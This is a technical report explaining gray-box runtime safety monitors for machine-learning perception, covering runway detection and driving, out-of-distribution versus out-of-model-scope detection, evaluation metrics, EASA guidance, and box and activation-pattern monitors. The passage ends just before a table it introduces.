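# Gray-box safety monitoring of machine-learning components

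## What is a safety monitor, and what makes one gray-box?

Gray-box safety monitoring guards against a trained machine-learning model's mistakes while the model is in use. A separate component reads the model's inputs, internal computations and outputs, and raises an alarm when these suggest an error, without changing the model. Most work on such monitors concerns machine perception, the part of a car, aircraft or robot that turns camera images and other sensor signals into estimates of what is around it.

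An aircraft that lands with the help of a camera needs software to find the runway in each image, because its position is calculated from where the runway appears. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) used a small neural network from the YOLO family of object detectors for this, tuned on 6,410 synthetic images of 22 runways. For each new image, the network returns a rectangle around the supposed runway and a confidence score. The researchers counted a rectangle as correct only if its overlap with the true one was at least 70% of the area the two cover together, a stricter threshold than the usual 50%. On images of 79 other runways, the network got about one in five wrong.

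Such answers should not reach a flight computer unchecked, so Dario and colleagues added a safety monitor, a second component that accepts or rejects the network's answer for each image. The network is called the monitored model. The monitor checks each answer without a runway detector of its own. It compares numbers from inside the network with numbers recorded on earlier images where the network was right, and it rejects the answer if the new numbers do not fit the recorded ones.

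### Safety monitors before machine learning

The idea of a safety monitor predates neural networks and comes from dependability engineering, the study of how to build systems that people can justifiably rely on. Engineers can try to prevent faults, find and remove them, or forecast how many remain. Fault tolerance assumes that some will remain and tries to stop them from causing a catastrophe. A safety monitor is a fault-tolerance mechanism. According to *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, a survey by Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024), it checks whether the system is violating specific safety properties and, if so, triggers a corrective action. Other names for it include "safety kernel" and "safety bag". Designers try to keep it simple because a monitor has to be more reliable than what it guards.

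A safety property is a condition that must hold for the system to be safe. Engineers usually get it from a hazard analysis, first in ordinary language and then in terms of something measurable. For a mobile robot in a factory, the survey's example of the first kind is that the robot must not collide with a human. The measurable version compares the robot's braking distance with the distance to the nearest obstacle that its laser senses. Sharifi, Stocco and Briand (2024), in *System Safety Monitoring of Learned Components Using Temporal Metric Forecasting*, give one for an aircraft taxiing along a runway, which must stay within 5 meters of the centerline. If $d$ is the actual distance from the centerline in meters, their safety metric is

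$$y = |d| - 5,$$

and the aircraft violates the requirement as soon as $y$ reaches zero.

The protective action depends on the machine. Sharifi and colleagues mention an emergency stop and a switch to a less efficient component that engineers trust more. For cars, *MarMot* (Ayerdi, Iriarte and colleagues, 2023) adds slowing down and handing control to the driver. In the runway experiment, the action is only to reject the answer for a single image. Occasional rejections are harmless, but an aircraft whose monitor rejects most images would need another way to land.

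Rules like these work because something other than the suspect component measures the quantity in question. The laser returns the distance to an obstacle whether or not the robot's planning software has made a mistake. Camera perception usually has no such independent check. The emergency braking system in the survey by Ferreira and colleagues, for example, should stop the car for a pedestrian but only slow it slightly for a moving vehicle. A laser can detect an object but can't tell which of the two it is, and a rule that stopped the car for every object would make the car nearly useless. The camera image contains the information needed, but no one knows how to write a rule over raw pixel values that picks out pedestrians, which is why the car uses a neural network. Ferreira, Guiochet and colleagues (2021) conclude in *Benchmarking Safety Monitors for Image Classifiers with Machine Learning*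 that for image classification there is usually no sensor, and no software free of machine learning, that could confirm or refute the prediction.

In the runway case, position data from satellite navigation can show whether the aircraft is inside the approach cone the system was designed for, and Dario and colleagues use simulated position data for this check. But the network can still draw its rectangle in the wrong place when the aircraft is well inside the cone. If the satellite position were accurate enough to compute where the runway should appear in the image, there would be much less reason to have the camera model.

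Engineers can, to some extent, write rules over the model's outputs and internal values instead. A detected object that flickers in and out of successive video frames probably indicates a mistake, and a simple check on the outputs will catch it. Such checks miss many errors, though, because a wrong answer can be steady from frame to frame. Rules over a network's internal values are even harder to write. An engineer can explain why a braking distance of 40 meters is dangerous when the obstacle is 30 meters away, but not why a value of 2.7 in a particular neuron is dangerous. Dario and colleagues therefore describe such rules as opaque and uninformative for system safety.

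Builders have instead derived the rule from data. They run the model on its training examples, record what its inputs, internal values or outputs normally look like, and have the monitor raise an alarm when a new case departs from that record. Ferreira and colleagues, in the 2021 benchmark, call these monitors data-based, as opposed to rule-based. A data-based monitor is harder to justify than the braking rule, which can be defended from physics, because it rests on examples, often the same ones the model learned from. How far to trust the monitor is therefore a separate open question.

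The new monitor also checks a different property. The old one checked whether the aircraft was within 5 meters of the line, while the new one checks, in effect, whether the model's answer is right. A wrong answer doesn't always create a hazard. Sharifi and colleagues imagine a car that keeps a safe distance from a horse-drawn carriage even though its detector has mistaken the carriage for a truck. Most monitors of machine-learning models look for errors and leave the rest of the system to determine which ones matter.

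### What there is to read

A neural network is a chain of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, forms weighted sums of them, and passes each sum through a simple function. A common choice is the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the others unchanged. Training adjusts the weights, which stay fixed once it ends. A layer's outputs for a given input are called its activations, and they are different for every image.

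Schotschneider, Pavlitska and Zöllner (2025), in *Runtime Safety Monitoring of Deep Neural Networks for Perception*, split a network into two parts. The first, $\Phi$, turns an input $x$ into internal values $z = \Phi(x)$, and the second, $\Psi$, turns those into an output $y = \Psi(z)$. A monitor can read $x$, $z$ or $y$. If it reads $z$, someone has to choose which layer or layers to use, since a large network has many. Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling (2019), in *Outside the Box*, call these the watched layers. Their monitor is built for a network that has already been trained, and it needs access to the watched layers' outputs.

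In a classifier, a network that sorts inputs into categories, the last activations before the output deserve a name of their own. They are the logits, one raw score $s_i$ for each category $i$. The softmax function turns them into numbers that add up to one:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}.$$

The largest $p_i$ is the softmax confidence, which is not a reliable estimate of the probability that the answer is right. Suppose a classifier has three categories with logits 4, 1 and 0. Its softmax confidence is about 94%. If the logits are instead −6, −9 and −10, every category scores badly, but the confidence is still about 94% because softmax depends only on the differences between the logits. Ferreira and colleagues report wide agreement that softmax normalizes scores, was never designed to yield meaningful probabilities, and is often overconfident. Much of the need to look further into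 the network comes from this unreliability.

*TERMon* (2026) describes a hardware monitor for small embedded computers that takes only eight numbers from each run of a model. Two, the mean and standard deviation of the input, show whether the incoming data have changed. Three more summarize activations, including the average activation after the ReLU in the first convolutional layer (an early layer that looks for small local patterns) and the fraction of activations there that are zero. The last three describe the confidence profile of the output. The monitor computes each number as the data pass by, without storing the full set of activations or running the model a second time.

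What a monitor can catch depends on where it observes the system. Input monitors do not depend on the model, which makes them easy to develop separately. But they are poorly suited to predicting where a particular model will fail, because two networks trained on the same examples can behave differently on a new one. Activations reflect the model's own processing, but they consist of a great many numbers, and there is no settled guidance on which layer to monitor. Outputs are easy to read but have the overconfidence just described. Reading deeper into the model does not always help, as some figures below will show.

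### From a score to an alarm

A monitor typically reduces whatever it reads to a single score that should be high when the model is wrong. It raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. Two rates describe how well the monitor works. The detection rate, which machine-learning papers call recall or the true-positive rate, is the share of the model's errors that set off the alarm. The false-alarm rate, or false-positive rate, is the share of correct answers that set it off.

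Moving the threshold trades one rate against the other. Suppose the model is wrong on two of five images, with monitor scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and right on the other three, with scores of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. With the threshold at 0.6, the monitor catches one of the two errors and raises no false alarm. Lowering the threshold to 0.3 catches both errors but also rejects one correct answer. No threshold gets everything right, because one correct answer (0.5) scored higher than one wrong answer (0.4).

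Researchers often want to compare monitors without choosing a threshold, and they usually do so with the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). The curve plots the detection rate against the false-alarm rate at every threshold. The area under it is the probability that a randomly chosen error gets a higher score than a randomly chosen correct answer. In the example, the error scores higher in five of the six such pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A monitor that guesses at random gets 0.5, and a perfect one gets 1.

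Advani, Hogale and Kumar (2026), in *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving*, used this measure on a network that draws lane maps from a car's camera images. They trained a probe, a small classifier that takes the unchanged network's activations as input, to predict which frames would have large geometric errors. The probe's AUROC was 0.780, while a monitor given only the network's finished lane map reached 0.825.

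AUROC has two weaknesses for safety work. First, it averages over all thresholds, including those that no operator would tolerate. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (Bakker and Louizos, 2026) therefore also reports the detection rate at a fixed false-alarm rate of 10%, which is closer to what a user would experience. Second, AUROC does not reflect how rare errors are. Suppose a model errs on one image in a hundred, and its monitor has a detection rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 10%. Out of 10,000 images, the monitor catches 90 of the 100 errors but also rejects 990 correct answers, so eleven out of twelve alarms are false.

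Even a 10% false-alarm rate is far too high for a vehicle. A warning is a false alarm if the car is inside its operational design domain (ODD), the specified conditions under which the system should work, and nothing unusual is happening. *Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns* (2020) gives 1% as an example of a rate too high for autonomous driving. At that rate, a monitor checking ten camera images a second would raise a false alarm every ten seconds on average.

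One way to set the threshold is to collect scores during normal operation, fit a probability distribution to them, and pick the value that normal scores will exceed only as often as the operator is willing to accept. Ayerdi and colleagues tried this for a lane-keeping car and found that the scores of some monitors did not follow any standard distribution. They instead used a cruder rule, a threshold proportional to the highest score in the training data. They also combined each score with those of the preceding frames, so that a single odd image would not stop the car. With either method, the false-alarm rate in service will match the intended rate only if the data in service resemble the data used to set the threshold.

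### What "gray-box" means

Dario and colleagues define a gray-box safety monitor as one that may observe any input, state or output of the machine-learning model but may not modify the model, for example by retraining it. They say the monitor in the runway experiment fits this definition. It reads logits from the detector and does not change the detector's weights.

The definition specifies what a monitor may do, but a monitor doesn't have to use everything it may read, so one that looks only at the model's output still qualifies. The monitor may also be trained. For example, training a probe on a model's activations changes the probe's weights but not the model's. The definition excludes methods that build a way of expressing doubt into the model itself, such as training a classifier jointly with an option to reject inputs. A monitor that meets the definition is often called post-hoc, because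 it is built for a model that has already been trained.

Schotschneider and colleagues describe the same idea without using the term "gray-box". They restrict their survey to monitors that operate outside the network, do not modify it, and can observe its inputs, internal representations or outputs. They favor these methods, which they call non-intrusive, because an unaltered network keeps its certification and avoids the cost of retraining, and because the monitor can be added to an existing system.

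The one-line definition does not settle whether some monitors count as gray-box. ThirdEye, a monitor for driving systems that several of these papers discuss, uses gradients to map where the network's attention falls. A gradient measures how strongly the output would respond to a small change in an earlier number in the computation. *MarMot* mirrors the camera image, runs the driving network on it a second time, and checks that the steering angle comes out reversed. Neither method alters the network's weights, but a gradient is not obviously a "state" of the model, and running a model again on an altered image is more than observing it. The most natural reading is probably that both are allowed, because the prohibition concerns changes to the model.

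A larger source of confusion is that "gray-box" already had a meaning in runtime verification, the branch of computer science that checks running programs against formal specifications. There the color describes how much the monitor's designer knows about what the system can do. *Gray-box Monitoring of Hyperproperties* (Stucki, Sánchez and colleagues, 2019) starts from a confidentiality policy under which any two runs of a program must show a certain event at the same moments. Two runs that disagree are a violation that nothing later can undo. Suppose the policy instead requires every run to have a different run that matches it. Observation alone then can't establish a violation, because a match might still turn up later, or establish that the policy holds, because the next run might have no match.

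Knowledge of the system can let a monitor reach a verdict when observation alone is not enough. Let $S$ be the set of behaviors that the system can produce. An observation $O$ permanently violates a policy, relative to $S$, if every behavior in $S$ that continues $O$ violates it. Black-box monitoring has to take $S$ to be every conceivable behavior. White-box monitoring uses an exact analysis of the system, and gray-box monitoring uses an approximation, such as a model obtained by analyzing the program's code. A smaller $S$ leaves fewer continuations that could still satisfy the policy, so some verdicts become possible that were not before. The runway monitor stores ranges of internal values but has no account of which runs the system can produce, so on this scale it would be black-box or close to it, however much of the network it reads.

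AI auditing has a third usage, in which the color describes how much access an auditor has. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes several kinds of access for outside experts who examine a system for risks. Black-box access lets an auditor send queries and see the answers. Gray-box access adds a limited view of the system's inner workings, such as neuron activations. White-box access is full access to the system, including its weights, activations and gradients, and the ability to fine-tune it (train it further). A separate category, outside-the-box access, covers things like documentation and training data.

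This is closer to the meaning in Dario and colleagues, but the two papers treat changes to the model differently. Casper and colleagues rank access from less to more, with the top level allowing an auditor both to read the model fully and to change it. Dario and colleagues separate these permissions, so a gray-box monitor may read everything in the model but change nothing. An auditor may therefore fine-tune a model to see whether training brings out a dormant harmful ability, but a gray-box monitor must not. It is also unclear how much gray-box access lets an auditor read. Casper and colleagues include activations in their definition of gray-box access, yet their overview of audit techniques says that those using weights or activations require more than gray-box access. The runway monitor's builders also needed the training images with their correct answers, which an auditor would have to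 request as outside-the-box access and may be unable to obtain in practice.

Much of the literature on driving and on language models uses "white-box" for monitors that Dario and colleagues would call gray-box. One example is a monitor that records a trained network's activation patterns on its training data and raises an alarm when a new pattern does not match, without changing the network. Sharifi and colleagues class monitors of neuron activation patterns as white-box because they use information internal to the model. They also include a method that uses only softmax confidence, which is arguably part of the output. Ayerdi and colleagues count a monitor as white-box if it watches the network's internal behavior, and Bakker and Louizos use "white-box monitoring" for probes that read the activations of language models they leave unchanged. Neither usage is wrong, because these papers use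 the color to describe what the monitor reads, while Dario and colleagues also use it to describe what the monitor must leave unchanged.

From here on, this report follows Dario and colleagues in calling a monitor "gray-box" if it may read any input, internal state or output of the model but may not modify or retrain the model. A monitor that reads the activations of an unmodified model therefore counts as gray-box, even if its authors call it white-box.

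## Should the monitor detect unfamiliar inputs or wrong answers?

The definition of gray-box monitoring limits what a monitor may do to the model but does not specify what the monitor should detect. Researchers have built monitors to detect operating conditions that the designers never meant the system to handle, inputs unlike the training data, and inputs on which the model gives a wrong answer. Many papers test how well a monitor recognizes unfamiliar inputs, but a good result is weaker evidence that the monitor will also stop wrong answers than these papers assume.

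### Three ways to draw the line

Engineers write down the operational design domain (ODD) before the system goes into service, usually as a list of conditions. Dario and colleagues list four for the runway detector: the runway has distinctive painted markings, the aircraft is inside the approach cone of exactly one runway, the whole runway is visible in the image, and it is daytime with clear weather. The cone is defined by numerical limits, such as an along-track distance of 0.08 to 3 nautical miles and an angle of no more than 4 degrees to either side. A rule can check a condition only if a sensor measures it. The data that came with the runway images did not include the weather, so the researchers checked only the cone.

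A system that leaves its ODD is working in conditions its designers did not plan for, where it may do worse, but this isn't always dangerous. Writing an ODD for a neural network is also awkward. As Dario and colleagues point out, engineers often use machine learning because they can't fully specify the conditions in which the system will work.

An input is out-of-distribution (OOD) if it does not come from the same distribution as the training data. One can think of the training images as a sample from a much larger supply. The in-distribution domain, $\mathcal{D}_{ID}$, contains whatever that supply could have produced. In their survey, Ferreira and colleagues sort unfamiliar inputs by what has changed:

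- In a covariate shift, the content is ordinary but the image looks different, because of fog, dusk or a noisy sensor.
- In a semantic shift, a familiar kind of object has unusual features or surroundings. Examples are an overturned truck, or pedestrians in winter clothes when the detector learned from summer images.
- Novelty is an object for which the model has no category, such as a dog crossing the road in front of a car whose network has no category for dogs. The model may cope with the other two changes, but it can't classify a novel object correctly.

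Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, argue that monitors should instead aim at the boundary of what the particular model gets right. Let $\mathcal{X}$ be the set of all possible inputs, $f(x)$ the model's answer to input $x$, and $\Omega(x)$ the true answer. The model's scope is

$$\mathcal{D}_f = \{x \in \mathcal{X} \mid f(x) = \Omega(x)\}.$$

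An input outside this set is out-of-model-scope (OMS). A perfect OMS monitor accepts every input in $\mathcal{D}_f$ and rejects every other.

The subscript $f$ indicates that the scope depends on the network. If engineers swap the network for another one trained on the same images, $\mathcal{D}_{ID}$ stays the same but the scope changes. The scope also depends on what counts as a correct answer, so the runway detector's scope would be larger under a looser overlap requirement. No one can map the full scope, since that would take the correct answer for every possible image. Testers can only check whether a given example lies inside it, and only if they know the correct answer for that example.

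### How the boundaries come apart

Guérin and colleagues show the difference between unfamiliar inputs and wrong answers using a classifier for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny photographs in ten categories. As they brightened the test photographs, the classifier's accuracy fell from 93.7% on the originals to 80.4% at a brightness factor of 2, 55.2% at a factor of 3, and 37.9% at a factor of 4. At the highest setting, the classifier mislabeled most photographs but still labeled one of a cat correctly. A monitor that rejected this image for its brightness would have discarded a correct answer. The classifier also mislabeled a photograph of a frog that had not been brightened, an error that a monitor would have missed if it accepted whatever resembled the training data.

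The ODD also differs from the other two boundaries. Suppose a car maker approves a pedestrian detector for use all year but trains it only on summer images. Images of pedestrians in winter coats are then inside the ODD but out of distribution. Images can also be in distribution but outside the ODD. Dario and colleagues checked the 12,212 training images that came with their runway dataset and found that only 7,868, about 64%, met the limits of the approach cone. They removed the rest before training. If they had trained a network on the full set, thousands of out-of-ODD images would have been in distribution.

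Rejecting unfamiliar inputs that the model handles well makes the system less available to do its job, while accepting familiar inputs that the model gets wrong makes the system less safe.

Another problem with detecting unfamiliar inputs is that nobody can say exactly where unfamiliarity begins. At a brightness factor of 2, the classifier is right about four times in five, and Guérin and colleagues see no objective way to decide whether such a photograph is out of distribution. They cite a finding that in spaces with as many dimensions as images have, new examples almost never fall between the training examples, so the network has to extrapolate even on ordinary test images. Strictly speaking, only the training images are certain to be in distribution. Asking people to label the strange images doesn't solve the problem, because images that are hard for people are not necessarily hard for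 the network.

Researchers disagree about how to classify even large groups of inputs, such as adversarial attacks. An adversarial attack is a change to an input, often too small for a person to notice, designed to make the model fail. Guérin and colleagues list such attacks among the kinds of OOD input that researchers test on. Dario and colleagues, three of whom also worked on the earlier paper, count them as errors on in-distribution inputs.

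Guérin and colleagues consider model scope free of this ambiguity, and for most test images it is, since the label is known and the answer either matches it or doesn't. But their brightened photographs include one of a dog so washed out that they ask whether it should still count as a dog. If there is no fact about what the picture shows, $\Omega(x)$ has no clear value, and it is unclear whether the image is in scope. This difficulty affects only badly degraded inputs, whereas the boundary of $\mathcal{D}_{ID}$ is unclear nearly everywhere.

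### What a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs would miss

Guérin and colleagues tested whether the two targets nearly coincide in practice, in which case the distinction would matter little. They used three sets of ordinary images: CIFAR-10, the similar CIFAR-100 with a hundred categories, and SVHN, which contains photographed house numbers. They paired each with nine sets of unfamiliar images. Three contained novel objects from other image collections, three contained the original test images after brightening, blurring or pixelation, and three contained images produced by adversarial attacks. Testing the resulting 27 sets on two network architectures, ResNet and DenseNet, gave 54 scenarios.

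In the first experiment, the researchers simulated a flawless OOD detector. They knew which images came from the unfamiliar set, so the simulated detector rejected all of those and accepted everything else. To see how well it stopped wrong answers, they measured its recall, or detection rate, and its precision, the share of its rejections that were errors.

At the accuracies quoted above, the classifier would get 63 of 1,000 original photographs wrong and 448 of 1,000 photographs brightened by a factor of 3, for a total of 511 errors. The flawless detector rejects every brightened photograph and no others. It therefore stops 448 of the 511 errors, a recall of about 88%, but it also discards 552 correct answers, so its precision is about 45%.

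Novel objects are the most favorable case for the detector, because every answer the model gives about them is wrong. The detector's precision on them was always perfect, but its median recall across the 18 novelty scenarios was below 0.93, so in at least half of those scenarios it missed more than 7% of the model's errors. Recall was even lower for altered images and adversarial attacks.

This result follows partly from how recall is calculated. A flawless OOD detector misses only errors on ordinary images, so its recall depends only on how often the model fails on those images and how many of the test errors come from unfamiliar ones. A better model would raise the figure, but the mix of images in such tests probably makes the detector look more useful than it would be in practice. Suppose the CIFAR-10 classifier sees 1,000 ordinary photographs and 1,000 of novel objects. It makes 63 errors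 on the ordinary photographs and 1,000 on the others, so the detector stops 1,000 of 1,063 errors, or 94%. With the same 1,000 ordinary photographs and only ten of novel objects, the detector stops ten of 73 errors, or 14%. A car on a normal day is much closer to the second situation, where detecting unfamiliar inputs will miss most of the model's errors unless the model is almost never wrong about familiar ones.

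The second experiment compared six real monitors. Outside-the-Box, built by Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling, and a monitor based on a statistical distance both read the activations of the last layer before classification. The other four compute a score from the logits. One uses softmax confidence, one uses energy, which combines all the logits, and two add a step called ReAct, which clips unusually high activations before the network computes the logits. For every pair of monitors, the researchers tested statistically whether one was consistently better across the 54 scenarios. They did this twice, once scoring the monitors on finding unfamiliar images and once on finding errors.

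Outside-the-Box clearly had the highest recall in detecting errors, but not in detecting unfamiliar images. The benefit of ReAct was also clearest for detecting errors. An engineer who chose a monitor based on published out-of-distribution (OOD) results could therefore choose the wrong one for detecting errors.

These experiments cover classifiers of small images, not detectors in moving vehicles. Five of the six monitors need a threshold, and the researchers gave each one the threshold that best balanced precision and recall. Engineers setting a threshold in advance would not know that value, so the comparison is weak evidence of how the monitors would perform in service. These limits don't affect the main point. Testers care about errors, and if they have labeled images, they can count the errors a monitor catches about as easily as the unfamiliar images it catches.

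Guérin and colleagues recommend including unfamiliar images when testing error detection, which they say researchers rarely do, and the survey by Ferreira and colleagues makes a related recommendation. A monitor may catch errors well in fog but poorly on novel objects, so its designers should test it on every threat that the safety analysis has identified. The choice between detecting unfamiliar inputs and detecting errors also affects how to build the monitor, because training examples that the model gets wrong are familiar but are poor examples of normal operation.

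### Keeping all three targets

Dario and colleagues (2026) accept that familiar inputs can produce errors, but they give each target its own monitor, without overlap, rather than relying on error detection alone. In their scheme, the in-distribution domain lies inside the ODD because engineers are supposed to collect training data that represent the ODD. That leaves three dangers: inputs outside the ODD, inputs inside it that are unlike the training data, and familiar inputs that the model gets wrong.

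They also specify what information each monitor uses. The ODD monitor applies rules to inputs and to other sensor data, such as the aircraft's position. The OOD monitor may use the model's input and possibly data about the conditions in which it was recorded, but nothing from inside the model. Only the OMS monitor reads the model's activations or outputs, so gray-box access to internal states matters only for that monitor. The ODD and OOD monitors can run before the model does.

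This is a stricter use of "OOD" than in most of the literature. Many methods published as OOD detectors, including most of the six compared above, read activations or logits. Dario and colleagues reclassify them as OMS monitors because an activation depends on both the input and how the model has processed it. If the values in a watched layer are far from anything recorded during training, the image may be strange, or it may be ordinary and the model may have misread it, and the activation alone isn't enough to tell which.

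If a monitor can only reject an answer, the cause of the problem doesn't matter. Guérin and colleagues treated OOD and OMS simply as two ways of scoring the same monitors. The cause matters when the system can react in more than one way. Ferreira and colleagues note that adjusting a faulty camera or switching to a backup sensor can help when the image is degraded. Neither will help with a novel object such as an overturned truck. The model cannot give a right answer for such an object, so the system's reaction should not depend on getting a better one.

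The separation is clearer for some inputs than for others. Dario and colleagues measure four properties of each image (brightness, saturation, entropy and the amount of edges) and reject images with extreme values. This can reveal noise or overexposure, but probably not an overturned truck on a sunny day, because the image's overall statistics can be ordinary. Dario and colleagues acknowledge that detecting semantic shifts requires a method complex enough to interpret what the image shows. That method will often be a second neural network, which brings back the original ambiguity, because an odd reading may be the fault of either the image or the second network.

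The best evidence for keeping an OOD monitor comes from the runway experiment, where the researchers also tested deliberately degraded images. Under the heaviest random noise, the detector was wrong on about 82% of images. The monitor designed to catch errors, which read the detector's logits, caught only about 6% of these errors. Dario and colleagues suggest that a monitor tied to the model's internals is affected by the same disturbances as the model. The OOD monitor, which used image statistics, caught all the errors, but it did so by rejecting every image. In the heaviest fog, the detector was still right on about 71% of images, and the OOD monitor rejected almost all of those too.

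The dispute is narrower than the 2022 paper's title suggests. Both papers judge a monitor by the wrong answers it stops and the right ones it discards. The later paper adds that checking for unfamiliar inputs can work well for stopping wrong answers when the input is badly degraded, though it works poorly for the model's everyday mistakes.

### What European aviation guidance asks for

Aviation regulators have so far asked for some detection of both unfamiliar inputs and wrong answers. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) set out its expectations in Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine learning (March 2024), which applies to systems that assist people or work in a team with them. The paper is not binding law, and EASA describes it as a first set of objectives rather than definitive guidance.

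EASA distinguishes the operational domain of the whole system from the ODD of the machine-learning component. The ODD needs more detail because it guides the choice of training data. The applicant (the company seeking approval) should design the system so that it can monitor whether its inputs stay within the component's ODD "both in terms of input parameter range and distribution". The range sets the limits on each quantity, such as the angles of the approach cone, and the distribution describes how often different values occur. A series of landings could stay within every limit but cluster in a part of the cone with little training data. This objective therefore covers what Dario and colleagues call ODD monitoring and much of what they call OOD monitoring.

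Other objectives in the same paper are closer to error detection. The system should be able to monitor whether its outputs stay within specified performance boundaries. It should also give a level of confidence in its output, based on actual measurements or quantified uncertainty, and monitor whether that level is high enough. Raw softmax confidence would be a weak basis for that level. The applicant should also ensure that the system records the results of all this monitoring.

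Monitoring supplements the evidence that applicants must produce before the system enters service. According to Stefani (2026), EASA's guidance requires applicants to prove that they have verified the component across all relevant conditions in its ODD. Ferreira and colleagues consider it impossible to validate a complete ODD for data with as many dimensions as camera images. If they are right, some untested conditions will always remain inside the approved domain, and checking only the domain's limits will not reveal them.

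The rules are still developing. In November 2025 EASA proposed its first detailed specifications on the trustworthiness of AI in aviation, which it presents as a response to the requirements of the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act. Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) reported a three-month consultation and a plan for a second proposal in 2026. In June 2026 EASA (2026) released a proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper, extending it to advanced automation, where a human may not be present, and invited comments until August 12. In a paper for a September 2026 conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) suggested that regulators ask applicants how they will detect declining performance, drifting data and unexpected behavior after deployment.

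The monitoring objectives in Issue 02 do not mention activations, so an applicant could try to meet them with a monitor that reads only inputs and outputs. The objectives also do not set a minimum share of wrong answers that a monitor must catch, or a maximum share of correct answers that it may reject.

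## How do boxes and stored activation patterns detect an abnormal internal state?

Two designs from 2018 and 2019 record a model's normal activations in a simple form, and later work has built on both. One stores the range of values each neuron took on the training data, while the other stores only which neurons were on and which were off.

### Ranges of neuron values

Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling introduced the box monitor in *Outside the Box*, using an idea from program analysis. An engineer checking a program often can't follow every value a variable might take, so the engineer uses an interval that contains all of them. The box monitor likewise uses intervals to contain the values of neurons. It assumes that layers near the output respond similarly to inputs of the same class and differently to inputs of different classes.

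Building the monitor takes four steps:

1. Run the training data through the network and record the watched layer's activations for every input that the network classifies correctly.
2. Group the recorded activations by class.
3. Divide each class into clusters of similar activations. Henzinger and his co-authors use k-means, which assigns each point to the nearest of $k$ centers, and they raise $k$ until the relative improvement in fit drops below a chosen value $\tau$.
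4. For each cluster, store the lowest and highest value of each neuron.

For a layer of $d$ neurons, the stored values define a box

$$B = [l_1, u_1] \times [l_2, u_2] \times \dots \times [l_d, u_d].$$

In operation, the monitor looks up the boxes for the class that the network predicts. It accepts the prediction if the new activations lie inside at least one of these boxes, and otherwise it raises an alarm. Activations are outside a box if even one neuron is outside its range for that box.

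Suppose the watched layer has two neurons, and four correctly classified images of trucks give the activations (1.0, 2.0), (1.3, 2.5), (1.5, 2.6) and (1.8, 3.2). With one cluster, the box is [1.0, 1.8] × [2.0, 3.2]. The network then labels a new image a truck, with activations (2.0, 2.9). The monitor raises an alarm because the first value is above 1.8. Another image labeled a truck gives (1.2, 3.1). The monitor accepts it because the box stores only a separate range for each neuron, not how the neurons relate. In training, the two values rose together, and no truck combined such a low first value with such a high second one.

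Clustering helps with this. If the first two training points form one cluster and the last two another, the boxes shrink to [1.0, 1.3] × [2.0, 2.5] and [1.5, 1.8] × [2.6, 3.2], and (1.2, 3.1) lies outside both. But (1.4, 2.55) also lies outside both, even though it is halfway between the two middle training points and is probably normal.

Another remedy is a tighter shape that program analysts call an octagon. It also bounds the sum and difference of every pair of values. The second neuron exceeded the first by 1.0 to 1.4 in training but exceeds it by 1.9 at (1.2, 3.1), so an octagon would reject that point. Octagons are slow to compute because there are so many pairs, 3,486 for a layer of 84 neurons. On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, octagons on one layer took 121 seconds, while boxes on four layers took 2. The boxes also caught more unfamiliar digits and raised fewer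 false alarms.

Operators can loosen the monitor by enlarging the boxes. The point (2.0, 2.9) would fall inside the original truck box if every side grew by half around the box's center. In a test with five familiar and five unfamiliar digits, an enlargement factor of 0.09 removed all the false alarms, but the researchers found that factor by looking at the test results.

Boxes need little memory or computing power, although Schotschneider and colleagues remark that methods reading internal activations often need a lot of computing power. Each box stores two numbers per neuron, however many training examples went into it, so a layer of 84 neurons with ten classes and ten clusters per class needs 16,800 numbers. On a 2019 laptop, clustering the activations for the MNIST training images took about 159 seconds, building the boxes took about 8 seconds, and checking 10,000 test images took about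 2 seconds, or 0.2 milliseconds per image.

The box idea also arose independently in formal verification, according to the tutorial *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)* (Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan, 2023). Proving that a large vision network never gives a dangerous output is usually infeasible because there are too many possible images. Proving that no activations inside a given box lead to a dangerous output is much easier because the proof involves only the layers after the watched one. The proof holds only while the activations stay in the box, so the monitor checks this during operation. This use requires a box with definite edges, but it doesn't assume that values outside the box are signs of error.

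### Patterns of on and off

In *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns*, Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka (2018) record only whether each neuron's value after a ReLU is zero (0) or positive (1), so a layer of $d$ neurons gives a pattern of $d$ bits. For each class, the monitor stores the patterns of the training images that the network classified correctly. It raises an alarm when a new image's pattern is not among those stored for the predicted class.

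Ordinary new images often produce patterns that differ slightly from every stored one. The monitor therefore also accepts patterns within a chosen Hamming distance $\gamma$ of a stored pattern, meaning that they differ from it in at most $\gamma$ bits. If the only stored pattern is 001 and $\gamma = 1$, the monitor accepts 001, 101, 011 and 000. It rejects 111, which differs from 001 in two bits.

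The accepted set grows quickly, because a single 40-bit pattern has 820 others within a distance of 2 and a class may have thousands of stored patterns. Cheng and his co-authors keep the set in a binary decision diagram, a graph with one yes-or-no question per neuron, in which identical branches are merged. To look up a pattern, the program follows one path through the graph, which takes at most one step per neuron. Enlarging the set is also simple. For 001, the program frees one bit at a time, which gives –01, 0–1 and 00– (a dash stands for either value), and combines the results.

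Patterns and boxes miss different abnormal states. All four trucks in the earlier example have the pattern 11, so a pattern monitor would accept both (2.0, 2.9) and (200, 290). Now suppose one training image gives (3.0, 0) and another gives (0, 2.0). A single box around them is [0, 3.0] × [0, 2.0], which contains (2.5, 1.5). The pattern monitor has stored only 10 and 01 because the two neurons were never on together, so with $\gamma = 0$ it rejects this point.

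The first results depend heavily on $\gamma$. Cheng and colleagues monitored an MNIST classifier that misclassified 1.19% of validation images. The last column below is calculated from the others. For example, at $\gamma = 0$, 10.70% of 7.66% is 0.82% of all images, or about 69% of the errors.

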